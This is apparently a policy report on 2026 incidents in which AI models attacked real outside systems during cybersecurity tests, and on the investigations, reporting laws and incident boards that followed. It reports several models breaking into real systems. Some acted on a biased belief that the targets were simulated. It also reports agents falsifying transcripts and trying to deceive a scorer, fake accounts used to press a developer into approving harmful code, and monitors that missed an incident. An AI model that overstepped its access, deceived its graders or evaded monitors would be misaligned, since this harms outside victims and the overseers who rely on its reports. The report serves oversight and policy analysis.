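Anthropic chose the 141,006 runs because it believed they were the ones in which Claude could have reached the internet. It searched them with AI agents, partly so that it could disclose any incidents quickly. In August, before METR had reported anything, staff gathering transcripts for its outside investigation found another set with internet access, which included the January case.

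Anthropic's wording suggests that its mistake was in choosing which transcripts to examine, since it found the January case once it scanned the missing set. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including all those from the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, many from tests unrelated to cybersecurity, and others from training. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those in the second. The search found the same four cases again and no others of "similar or worse severity".

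### How much a clean search proves

A search like this provides good evidence of any break-in it finds, because investigators can read the transcript and compare it with the victim's logs. If it finds none, the reliability of that result depends on the search's miss rate (the share of real cases it would overlook), which Anthropic's summary of the search doesn't include.

Finding the four known cases again is weak reassurance. A search that missed half of all real cases would still have a one-in-16 chance of finding all four. The test was also easy, because the people who designed the search already knew about those cases.

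Either stage could miss a case. The first would discard a transcript if the signs of internet access took an unexpected form. In the second, Claude might wrongly classify a real system as simulated because another Claude model had said it was. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event, the monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because they relied on that reasoning and classified the environment as simulated. The second stage of the big search did catch the incident, though it might still make this mistake in other cases.

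Checking a random sample of the discarded transcripts would not help much, because serious incidents are rare. Suppose Anthropic read three million of the roughly 472 million transcripts and found no incidents. By the usual statistical rule, it could be 95% confident that fewer than one in a million contained one, but more than 400 transcripts with incidents could still be among those it had not read.

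A better method would be to hide altered copies of known incidents among the transcripts and count how many the search finds. People who did not design the search should write the copies. METR could also run its own search. If each search found cases that the other had missed, there would probably be more that both had missed.

Anthropic also decided what counted as "similar or worse severity", so the September result provides little evidence about milder cases. A month later, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) revealed that Anthropic had reported further incidents involving government systems. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) describes them as a series of unintended actions affecting outside organisations. This does not prove that the September search failed, because the incidents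 might have been milder or more recent, or come from records outside the search. To determine which explanation is right, outsiders would need to know whether the transcripts were among the 481 million and, if so, how the search had assessed them.

### Misconfiguration or misalignment?

In July Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", the harness being the software that runs a test. By this account, people had left a connection open and given Claude false information about it, and Claude had made an understandable mistake. By September the company also blamed misalignment, meaning that the models had behaved in ways their developer did not want. It said their reasoning about whether the systems were real had been biased, and that they had been recklessly willing to do harm in pursuit of the flag.

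The argument for misconfiguration is that Claude would have had no outside systems to enter if the environment had been properly sealed. Anthropic still believes that the incidents would not have happened in that case. Its researchers also reran the models from points in the original transcripts, with changes, and found that the instructions affected the models' behaviour. When they added a firm note prohibiting access to the real company's site, Opus 4.7 left the site alone every time. The research model, when given a legitimate way to abandon its task, always did so soon after losing its target.

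The case for misalignment took longer to build. In July, Anthropic had relied heavily on what the models wrote. Mythos 5 kept calling the internet a simulation, and the company treated this as a sincere belief. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims on that basis.

Anthropic's researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the transcript in isolation. The copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems, whereas the original model had clearly said so for only 1%. The comparison is a little unfair, because the researchers asked the copies directly and nobody had asked the original. But the original failed to address whether the evidence was real for only 27% of it, and described 72% as part of the simulation.

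In another experiment, researchers went back to the point just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan and added signs that the system was real. The model then wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from 11%, but it still went ahead roughly 45% of the time, about as often as before. If it had gone ahead only because it mistakenly thought the target wasn't real, it should have become more cautious. It did abandon that route when a line of text explicitly placed the system on the public internet, so its stated belief had some effect on its actions.

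The reruns also cast doubt on the most hopeful part of the July report. Anthropic had noted that its newest model, the research model, was the only one to stop when it recognised a real target, and had cautiously suggested that more advanced models might behave better. When researchers reran that model from the same point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original outcome may have been luck.

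Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but assumed it had permission to attack it. When researchers asked who had given permission, it conceded every time that its actions were not allowed.

The most direct way to test whether the model itself contributed is to put a different model in the same position. In reruns from the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, it held back on its next turn only about 23% of the time. Most other versions of Claude held back more than half the time, and the newer Opus 5 did so every time. The test covers only one step of a run with more than 1,800 actions, so another model might still have done something harmful later, but it is good evidence that the choice of model mattered.

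Both explanations are therefore right, but not equally in every case. The open connection was a cause of all four incidents. The evidence that the model's own behaviour contributed is strongest for Mythos 5 and weakest for the early Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has studied less and which would probably have quit if the command had worked.

Anthropic could not find a single root cause in its training. It reports that biased reasoning is less common in newer models and that more alignment training reduces it. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic ran these tests on its own models, but it has published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others can check that part of the analysis.

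Anthropic had also given the earlier explanation to Congress, in a letter it later walked back, according to a list by the critic Nathan Calvin in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. In it, Anthropic attributed the incidents to the misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Read narrowly, that may be true, since the September assessment found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task. But a model can behave dangerously without having goals of its own, and a member of Congress could easily have missed the distinction. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed that the matter "could have been handled better".

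### The partner, the victims and the British incident

Almost everything public about these cases comes from Anthropic. It blames the open connection on a "misunderstanding" with Irregular, which was conducting its own investigation in July. Anthropic says it has now notified all the affected organisations. No findings from Irregular's investigation or accounts from those organisations appear to be public.

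Irregular's account matters because the misunderstanding was between two companies. Their contract and messages would probably show who was supposed to seal the environment and who was supposed to check that it was sealed. Anthropic wrote that it was following a "blameless" approach and would plan its repairs as though it alone were responsible. That is a sensible way to get repairs made, but it doesn't establish who made which decision. Anthropic has since set requirements that outside partners must meet before they test unreleased models without cybersecurity safeguards.

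The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported a separate incident on 4 August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve harmful code. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so an accidentally open connection cannot explain this incident. That strengthens the case that Mythos 5's behaviour was itself a problem.

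Both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. XenoSpectrum reports that they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because the models knew they were being evaluated. Anthropic's results don't rule out the second explanation. In its simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after writing that the environment was simulated. They were correct, so the test can't show what they would do if they mistook a real environment for a simulated one.

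### What METR can see and what it can publish

By 9 September, Anthropic had signed an eight-week agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who may share confidential information. This access is much broader than METR had at OpenAI. Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as METR thought necessary, but the agreement can be extended only if both sides consent.

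Its summary of the agreement does not say whether the company can edit or block the report. Those terms differed between two other METR projects at Anthropic.

| | Incident investigation | October review | November assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The four incidents | Anthropic's claims about the risk from misaligned models | How far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research |
| Evidence | Transcripts and staff | Anthropic's internal risk report only | The internal risk report and extensive other private data |
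| Anthropic's control over the text | Not mentioned in its summary | Could veto publication or redact any part | Could redact any non-public information |
| What Anthropic did | No report yet | Redacted nothing | Redacted most of the most informative evidence |

The October review, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), discloses minor changes made after feedback from Anthropic, none of which altered its conclusions. Anthropic never used its veto, but a veto can still affect a report because authors who know about it may soften their criticism in advance. Readers also see only the reviews that the company allowed, and the public might never have learned of this one if Anthropic had blocked it.

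The terms changed quickly. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it was giving six METR staff almost the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team. Anthropic would have no veto over publication of the METR staff's risk analysis, according to 日本時事新聞's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), a Japanese news report.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows a drawback of wider access. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could help other AI developers. That reason is legitimate, but a company could apply it to almost anything interesting about its research.

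METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. In its earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR could say that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. It could not say that in November, but the table at least lets readers see which conclusions they have to take on trust. METR warned, however, that some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

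METR was able to publish an unwelcome finding despite the redactions. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic to oversee it. Some METR staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and METR accepts free use of the companies' models. METR told the press it had only about 35 employees. Anthropic can also withdraw METR's access. The November finding is evidence against the idea that METR simply protects Anthropic, but it doesn't answer the point about access.

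If the eight weeks began by 9 September, they ended by 4 November unless the two sides extended them. On 5 December, METR's front page listed its investigation at OpenAI and its November assessment of Anthropic, but no report on the four incidents.

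## Reporting duties and regulators' powers

METR could study records at OpenAI and Anthropic only because both companies agreed. The law can give public authorities a stronger position through reporting duties and compulsory powers. A reporting duty obliges a company to tell an authority that an incident happened. Compulsory powers let the authority demand evidence and check what the company told it.

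In the Cruise case, the company's crash report to NHTSA omitted the dragging, and NHTSA learned of it from a video it had requested.

### What developers must report

Three American states have passed reporting laws for the developers of the most powerful AI models. Only the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, was in force in the summer of 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027. The RAISE Act's final text is the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), and SB 315 is the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

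The duty falls on "frontier developers", which have trained or begun training a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident", which the three laws define in almost identical words. It means any of the following:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs), or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
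- harm resulting from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk"
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this behaviour, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades control, or carries out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight.

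The European Union's AI Act takes a different approach. Providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" must report serious incidents. Sidhu and colleagues quote the Act's definition, which covers an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to

- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
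- serious harm to property or the environment.

Providers must report these incidents "without undue delay". The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary code for general-purpose AI (GPAI), sets the specific deadlines. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, EU regulators will treat adherence to the code as evidence that a company complies with the Act.

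| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the attorney general | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
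| When the clock starts | The developer discovers the incident | The developer determines that an incident occurred, or has enough facts for a reasonable belief | The developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief | The company becomes aware that its model was involved |
| Does the public see it? | No | No | No | The code does not require publication |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, all three states also require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

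The state laws require developers to report very little information. California's form covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of a model, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. Developers may amend a report when they learn more, but don't have to. Under the EU code, companies must report much more, including the harm, the victims and the chain of events. They must update the authorities at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved, and send a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of resolving it.

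The state laws exempt incident reports from public-records requests. California's legislators reasoned that publishing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Each state will instead publish an annual summary of anonymised, combined information, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

### Would a break-in during a test count?

Suppose a model breaks into another company's systems during an internal test and copies private data, but nobody is hurt. This is roughly what happened in the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents of 2026, and it is surprisingly unclear how the laws apply.

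| Rules | Would the developer have to report it? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The three state laws | Probably not, unless the model also deceived its developer | Whether any deception demonstrated a materially greater catastrophic risk |
| EU AI Act | Uncertain | Whether the loss of data is one of the listed harms, and whether the Act covers internal tests |
| EU code | Probably yes, within five days | Whether the Act's narrower definition overrides the code |

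The state laws do not exclude internal tests, and they cover models that the developer has not released. But two of the four clauses require death or bodily injury, so they do not apply here. The clause on catastrophic risk almost certainly does not apply either. It covers unsupervised cyberattacks, but on the most natural reading, a catastrophic risk has materialised only when the harm reaches 50 casualties or $1 billion. A fall in the developer's share price does not count towards the $1 billion.

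The remaining requirement is deception of the developer, so tricking the company under attack isn't enough. The clause makes an exception for tests designed to elicit "this behavior", which in context means deceiving the developer. A developer could argue that the exception applies because the test was designed to elicit hacking, but that looks weak on this reading.

OpenAI's case is close. Its agents falsified some transcript entries and tried to deceive the automated scorer, but OpenAI reported no effect on its monitors' logs, and the outside researchers found few attempts to deceive people. The law sets no test for "materially increased" catastrophic risk, so whether this behaviour demonstrated it is a matter of judgement. The argument for a report seems weaker in Anthropic's cases, since the company mainly described recklessness towards outsiders.

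If California's reporting duty applied to OpenAI, the deadline is also debatable. The report was due by 4 August if the clock started on 20 July, when the company found evidence that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. But if the message-board activity that responders traced on 27 June already counted as the incident, the deadline passed before OpenAI made any public statement.

Because the reports are confidential, outsiders can't check whether either company filed one. But if California's first summary shows no incidents for 2026, that would suggest that both companies decided the law didn't apply.

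Under the EU AI Act, the best argument for requiring a report is that copying people's personal data breaches rules that protect fundamental rights. Deleting or changing another company's records might also count as serious harm to property. Neither reading is certain, and the Act's definition leaves out near misses. The code sets a five-day reporting deadline for a "serious cybersecurity breach", which explicitly includes cyberattacks.

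The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* also provides that the Act's definitions prevail in a conflict. The Act doesn't list cybersecurity breaches as a separate harm, so a company could argue that it has to report a breach only if one of the Act's four harms follows. That would make the five-day deadline much less useful, and the drafters are unlikely to have intended it. If the deadline applied to Anthropic, which identified three cases on 24 July, its first report was due on 29 July, the day before it disclosed them publicly.

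Some worrying behaviour would probably fall below every reporting threshold. midian182 reports in *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* that investigators found unauthorised messages from AI agents on more than ten previously undisclosed websites, including a school chemistry wiki. The activity was closer to spam than to hacking. An authority looking for early signs of a problem would want to know about it, but none of these laws clearly requires anyone to report it.

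### What a report cannot provide

The company writes the report itself, and under the state laws the report is short. None of the three acts gives the receiving office a new power to demand transcripts or question staff about the incident. California's office must "review" each report, but the act doesn't entitle it to see what the developer left out.

Each state's attorney general can sue a large developer (one with annual revenue above $500 million) for failing to report. Once in court, the state could seek evidence from the company. California caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, while New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for repeat violations. Smaller frontier developers must also report, but the acts set no penalty if they don't.

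The laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. This matters because prosecutors in the Cruise case built their charge on a false report. But proving a statement false usually requires evidence from inside the company.

New York and Illinois go a little further. New York's regulators can write rules to obtain more information after an incident. From 2028, large developers in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that Illinois was the first state to require this. The auditor can see unredacted material, but its job is to check whether the developer follows its published safety framework, not to investigate the cause of a particular incident. The developer may forbid the auditor from copying or removing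 documents, and the state receives a redacted report.

EU law imposes a duty to report and gives regulators compulsory powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to request information, obtain access to models and order recalls (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Such access would let investigators test a developer's explanation directly, for example by rerunning the model, which METR and Redwood could not do at OpenAI.

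### What authorities did after the incidents

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer-protection agency in the United States, opened an investigation in the summer of 2026. It confirmed this on 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) called the investigation the first major American regulatory action after the incidents. The day before the confirmation, technology leaders had signed a self-regulation agreement at the White House.

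The FTC can compel companies to produce documents and testimony, so it could obtain evidence that OpenAI withheld from the researchers it had invited. But the FTC's investigation is about the risk to consumers, and much of what remains unexplained is about management. The agency might have little reason to ask why OpenAI's staff let a test continue in June unless the answer bears on that risk. The investigation was still open when the FTC confirmed it.

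In Europe, both companies first gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report relayed by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. On 14 October, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said without naming the companies that the office had sent requests about security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions include whether models run in environments they can't break out of. The investigation was still open on 17 October.

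The AI Act's application to these incidents is disputed. Lawyers argue that its research exemption puts testing outside the AI Office's powers. Their argument is strong for the unreleased research model behind most of OpenAI's incident, because the exemption covers work on a model before it goes on the market.

They have a weaker one about the agents that ran on the public model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The EU AI Act's Recital 115 also helps the AI Office, because it refers to serious incidents that "the development or use" of a model causes. A recital explains what legislators intended but doesn't create a duty by itself. The code likewise covers a model's "entire lifecycle", though a voluntary code can't extend the Act. A court may eventually have to decide, and until then a company could answer the AI Office's questions while denying that it is required to.

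Members of Congress began by sending letters. On 9 September Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to Sam Altman and asked for answers by 24 September. midian182 reports that Blumenthal asked about earlier containment failures, the websites agents had used and the restrictions on independent investigators. The question about restrictions concerns the terms OpenAI set for METR and Redwood.

Senator Josh Hawley sent 16 questions of his own, with a deadline of 1 October, and planned an investigation by a Senate subcommittee on disaster management. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that his letter called OpenAI's test and its reported failure to act on what it found "reckless". That may prove right, but OpenAI can fairly object that the senator leading the investigation judged the matter before he had the answers.

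A company can ignore a senator's letter or answer it selectively. It is unclear whether OpenAI answered either letter, and neither deadline had passed when the letters became public. Congress can also take testimony, and METR's president submitted a written statement about the case to the Senate in September. A committee would need to issue a subpoena to force OpenAI to hand over logs. LaCasse relays a report that House Democrats were preparing a select committee on AI with subpoena power in case they won back the chamber in November. Its supporters expected resistance from Democrats on committees that already oversee AI.

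### What enforcement does to candour

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their break-ins themselves, and investigations followed within months. Investigating a serious incident is reasonable, but it gives other companies a reason not to search thoroughly for incidents of their own. If Anthropic had never searched its transcripts, regulators might have had nothing to investigate there.

Penalties for failing to report don't solve this problem. California's 15-day deadline runs from when a developer discovers an incident, so a developer that never looks for incidents has no deadline to meet. New York and Illinois require less certainty, but a company must still know facts that would support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. The EU code does better by requiring companies to track serious incidents, including by checking police reports, media coverage and social media, and to help users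 and other outsiders report them. These measures would still miss an intrusion that nobody outside the company has noticed, so it would be useful to also require companies to search the logs of high-risk tests.

Voluntary disclosure has limits too, and compulsory powers are most useful for questions that a company would prefer not to answer. OpenAI excluded its own response from METR and Redwood's investigation, and the AI Office found the documents it received inadequate. The Dutch tax authority gave its regulator wrong answers for almost two years before correcting them.

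Confidential reporting protects companies mainly from publicity. None of the three state acts prevents the government from using a report against the developer that filed it. In Illinois the report goes straight to the attorney general, who can seek a fine. Companies have less to fear from the NTSB's conclusions, which litigants can't use in civil damages suits.

Staff also have to weigh how openly to speak, because a regulator may later demand the notes from a "blameless" internal review. California and Illinois protect employees who work on catastrophic risks if they tell authorities about a specific and substantial danger from such a risk, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give whoever made a report monthly updates on their response. In California, once an employee shows that reporting contributed to a punishment,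 the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have imposed the punishment anyway.

These rules protect people who report their employer, but they do much less for people who admit their own mistakes, and investigators often need such admissions. For example, whoever advised that OpenAI's test could continue on 27 June would gain little from whistleblower protection. New York's act has no whistleblower section.

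Authorities can also seek information from outside researchers. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, was due to speak at a closed briefing for members of Congress on 16 September. A speaker at such an event can decline to reveal confidential material, but a witness under subpoena usually can't refuse just because they signed a confidentiality agreement. METR and Redwood saw things at OpenAI that they couldn't publish and that an authority might want to know.

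If companies expect authorities to question the researchers they invite, they may show those researchers less or stop them from keeping notes. Illinois's lawmakers evidently foresaw part of this problem, since their act exempts auditors' working papers from public-records requests if the state obtains them. But the act doesn't stop the state from asking for the papers. An authority investigating an incident would usually do better to demand the original logs from the developer, because the logs are better evidence than a researcher's notes and demanding them does less to discourage companies from inviting researchers again.

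## A standing investigator for AI incidents: the Cyber Safety Review Board and current proposals

A standing investigator would ask what caused an incident and how to prevent another, as the NTSB did after the Tempe crash, whereas regulators usually demand evidence to find out whether a company broke the law. Several members of Congress want to create such an investigator for AI. The United States has already tried something similar for software in general with the Cyber Safety Review Board, which began work in 2022 and completed three reviews of cybersecurity problems before the Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025.

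### How the board worked

President Biden ordered the board's creation in 2021, loosely on the model of the NTSB. It belonged to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), and the head of CISA, the department's cyber defence agency, appointed its members. Of the twelve people who took part in its last completed review, eight represented federal bodies such as the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA), and four came from outside government, including executives from Verizon and a bank. DFRLab's *Future-Proofing the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) points out that members served part-time and kept their day jobs, whereas NTSB members work full-time.

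The board had little formal power. According to CISA's FAQ *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024), the board normally took a case only when the president, the homeland security secretary or CISA's director assigned one. It could not issue subpoenas, so it relied on companies to cooperate, and nobody had to follow its recommendations.

The board's first review covered Log4j, a widely used piece of software in which researchers had found a serious flaw in late 2021. The second covered Lapsus$, a hacking group that extorted money from its victims. About 100 organisations contributed to the two reviews. The second led the Federal Communications Commission to adopt rules in November 2023 against SIM swapping, in which a criminal takes over a victim's phone number. The commission's chairwoman said it was following the board's advice.

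### Microsoft and the stolen key

The third review is the best test of what such a board can do. In May and June 2023, hackers with apparent links to the Chinese government read email belonging to 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, including the US commerce secretary. They had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016. Microsoft's systems used such keys to sign proof that a user had logged in, so anyone who held one could forge that proof. The State Department spotted the intrusion before Microsoft did, using detailed logs it had paid extra for.

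On 6 September 2023, Microsoft published an explanation of how the hackers got the key. It wrote that a system crash in April 2021 had left the key in a diagnostic file, and that the hackers had broken into the account of an engineer who had access to that file. Microsoft admitted that it had no logs of the theft and called this route only "the most probable mechanism", but it stated as fact that the file had contained the key.

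Microsoft had never found such a file. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the company realised its mistake soon after publishing and admitted it to the board that November, but did not correct its public account. When the board asked in writing about a correction, Microsoft replied that explaining its deliberations would disclose privileged legal advice. On 5 March 2024 it promised an update in the "near future", and it published one a week later, eight days before the date on the board's report.

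Microsoft had told the board that the errors were "not material". The board rightly disagreed. Microsoft had considered 46 hypotheses and still did not know how or when the hackers had obtained the key, but customers who believed the September account would have assumed that Microsoft knew how the hackers got in and had closed the gap.

The board never found out either. But it got a false finding corrected, which outsiders could hardly have done because they could not have known that the file was missing. Companies sometimes correct themselves without a board, as Anthropic did when it withdrew much of its July 2026 explanation within six weeks. Microsoft took six months, and the timing supports the board's view that its repeated questions prompted the correction.

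The board also concluded that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate". Part of the evidence was Microsoft's 2021 decision to stop replacing this type of key by hand after the process led to a large outage. Microsoft had no automatic alert for old keys, so the 2016 key, which it had planned to retire in March 2021, still worked in 2023. Regular replacement would have made the stolen key useless, but it might not have prevented the intrusion. Nobody knows how the hackers stole this key, so they might have stolen a newer one the same way.

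The comparison with other cloud companies is better evidence about culture. The board interviewed several of Microsoft's competitors and found that they already had protections that Microsoft lacked, so it was not relying on hindsight. Some of the board's other reasons are weaker. The importance of Microsoft's products is a reason to expect more of the company, but it is not evidence of how the company behaved. The board also cited a later intrusion by Russian hackers, which was outside the scope of its review.

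Readers can't check much of this because many of the report's footnotes give the source only as "Anonymized" or "Microsoft, Board Meeting". The NTSB, by contrast, published its evidence on the Tempe crash in a public docket.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, responded by instructing all staff to put security first. *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?* (Greene, 2025) presents this as proof of the board's influence. Jeff Greene is hardly neutral, since he led the team that drafted Biden's order and advised the board's chair during the Microsoft review. Nadella's instruction also does not show that staff followed it, though it is a stronger response than most advisory committees get.

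### Criticism and dismissal

Board members had to disclose their finances, and career ethics lawyers at DHS decided when someone should step aside, for example because a case involved their employer or a competitor. Andrew Garbarino, the Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, therefore overstated the problem in 2025 when he warned that the board had "no accountability mechanism to prevent conflicts of interest", as Hanson (2026) reports in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant*. The main difficulty is that people who understand the technology tend to work for the companies concerned. Greene writes that members often had to step aside, and suggests letting the board appoint temporary voting members to replace the lost expertise.

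Officials can have conflicts of interest too, as Herr (2024) told the Senate. The Microsoft report describes how CISA and the FBI responded to the intrusion, and an official from each agency sat on the board. The report's criticism fell mainly on Microsoft. The evidence may well justify that, but the criticism would have been more convincing from a board without government members.

The choice of cases also drew criticism. Greene argues that the board should never have reviewed Lapsus$, because security companies had already studied the group thoroughly and the board had no special access. He considers Log4j a borderline case. He is right that a board should take cases in which it can learn something others can't. That rule would be easier to apply if the board chose its own cases, since officials might not assign one that embarrassed them.

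People disagreed most about whether the board should have subpoena power. Trey Herr, of the Atlantic Council think tank, called subpoenas "a basic and useful mechanism" at a Senate hearing in January 2024, while another witness opposed them, according to The Washington Times (2024). The Biden administration backed a limited power, for information the board could not get voluntarily. Only the federal members would have voted on a subpoena, so company executives on the board could not have helped issue one against a competitor.

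A subpoena for evidence would not have forced Microsoft to correct its public account, but subpoena power could help a board investigate a less cooperative company. The board learned that the file was missing because Microsoft told it, and another company might have kept quiet. Greene expects that a board with subpoena power would rarely need to use it.

Greene regards the board's closeness to CISA as perhaps the biggest mistake in its design. Late in 2024 the board began to review Salt Typhoon, a Chinese-backed group that had hacked nine American telecommunications companies. CISA was still helping with the response, and companies worried that it would share what they told it with the board. Greene spent a lot of time assuring them that it would not.

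That review ended on 20 January 2025, when DHS removed the members of all its advisory committees. In a memo, the acting secretary referred to "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*. Katie Moussouris, a former board member, told Axios that any new members would probably have to start from scratch (*Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench*, 2025).

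DHS officials could do this with a memo because the board was based on an executive order. The department had drafted a law to establish the board in statute, *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023), but Congress did not pass it. In February 2025 a senior DHS official told senators that the department would re-establish the board "at the right time", Cybersecurity Dive reported. Biden's order remains in force, but the board's seats were still empty in November 2026.

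### Proposals for AI

The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 revived the idea. A coalition of AI policy and safety groups asked the Trump administration for an independent investigation of the Hugging Face attack, according to MacKenzie's *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident*. That would have been a single inquiry, but others have proposed permanent bodies.

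Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, introduced a bill in September to create a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. According to Johnson (2026), in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*, the president would appoint five members to five-year terms, subject to Senate confirmation, and no more than three could belong to one party. The board's staff would include engineers and digital forensics experts.

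The ROOT CAUSE Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in the House on 17 November, would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA. Microsoft's email service, American air traffic control, JPMorgan Chase and an NSA network had all recently suffered outages. No official has blamed hackers. In *Quo iisti CSRB?*, Rosenzweig (2026) thought the organisations' explanations might be accurate but called them "self-serving", and wanted an independent board to examine the failures.

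At state level, the Aspen Policy Academy, which runs a policy training programme, has drawn up a framework for Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which exempts selected companies from some rules while it watches how their AI products perform. StateScoop's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?* explains that, under the framework, officials, developers and industry experts would investigate together when one of these products causes harm.

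*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024), published by the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a national hub for voluntary incident reports. The hub's staff could follow up credible reports, but it would not be an investigating board. Its likely host is NIST, the federal standards agency, which has no enforcement role.

| Proposal | What would start the work | Powers | Link to enforcement |
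|---|---|---|---|
| Markey's board | A hack by AI agents that affects federal systems or critical infrastructure, or a near miss | Can subpoena witnesses | Separate from regulators; assigns no legal fault |
| Utah framework | Harm from a generative AI product in the state's programme | Depends on cooperation | Aims at prevention rather than enforcement |
| Reporting hub | A voluntary report from a company, researcher or member of the public | Can follow up, but not compel | Host agency does not enforce, but might share reports with agencies that do |

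Markey's bill responds to incidents like the Hugging Face attack, but it might not cover that attack. Hugging Face is a private company, its site is not obviously critical infrastructure, and the attack was not a near miss because it succeeded. The proposed board could more easily examine the attack under its other task, studying weaknesses in the AI supply chain, since many developers download models from the site. A broader trigger for investigations would avoid this uncertainty about coverage. Hanson notes that the Cyber Safety Review Board's definition of a significant incident depended on harm rather than a hacker's involvement, so it could at least have covered an accidental outage.

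None of the federal boards would have an obvious reason to examine something like the Dutch benefits scandal, which involved neither a hack nor an outage. The Utah framework covers biased decisions, but only those made by products in the state's programme. The reporting hub has the widest scope. Croxton and colleagues prefer NIST to CISA partly because they doubt that CISA has the expertise to handle problems such as algorithmic discrimination.

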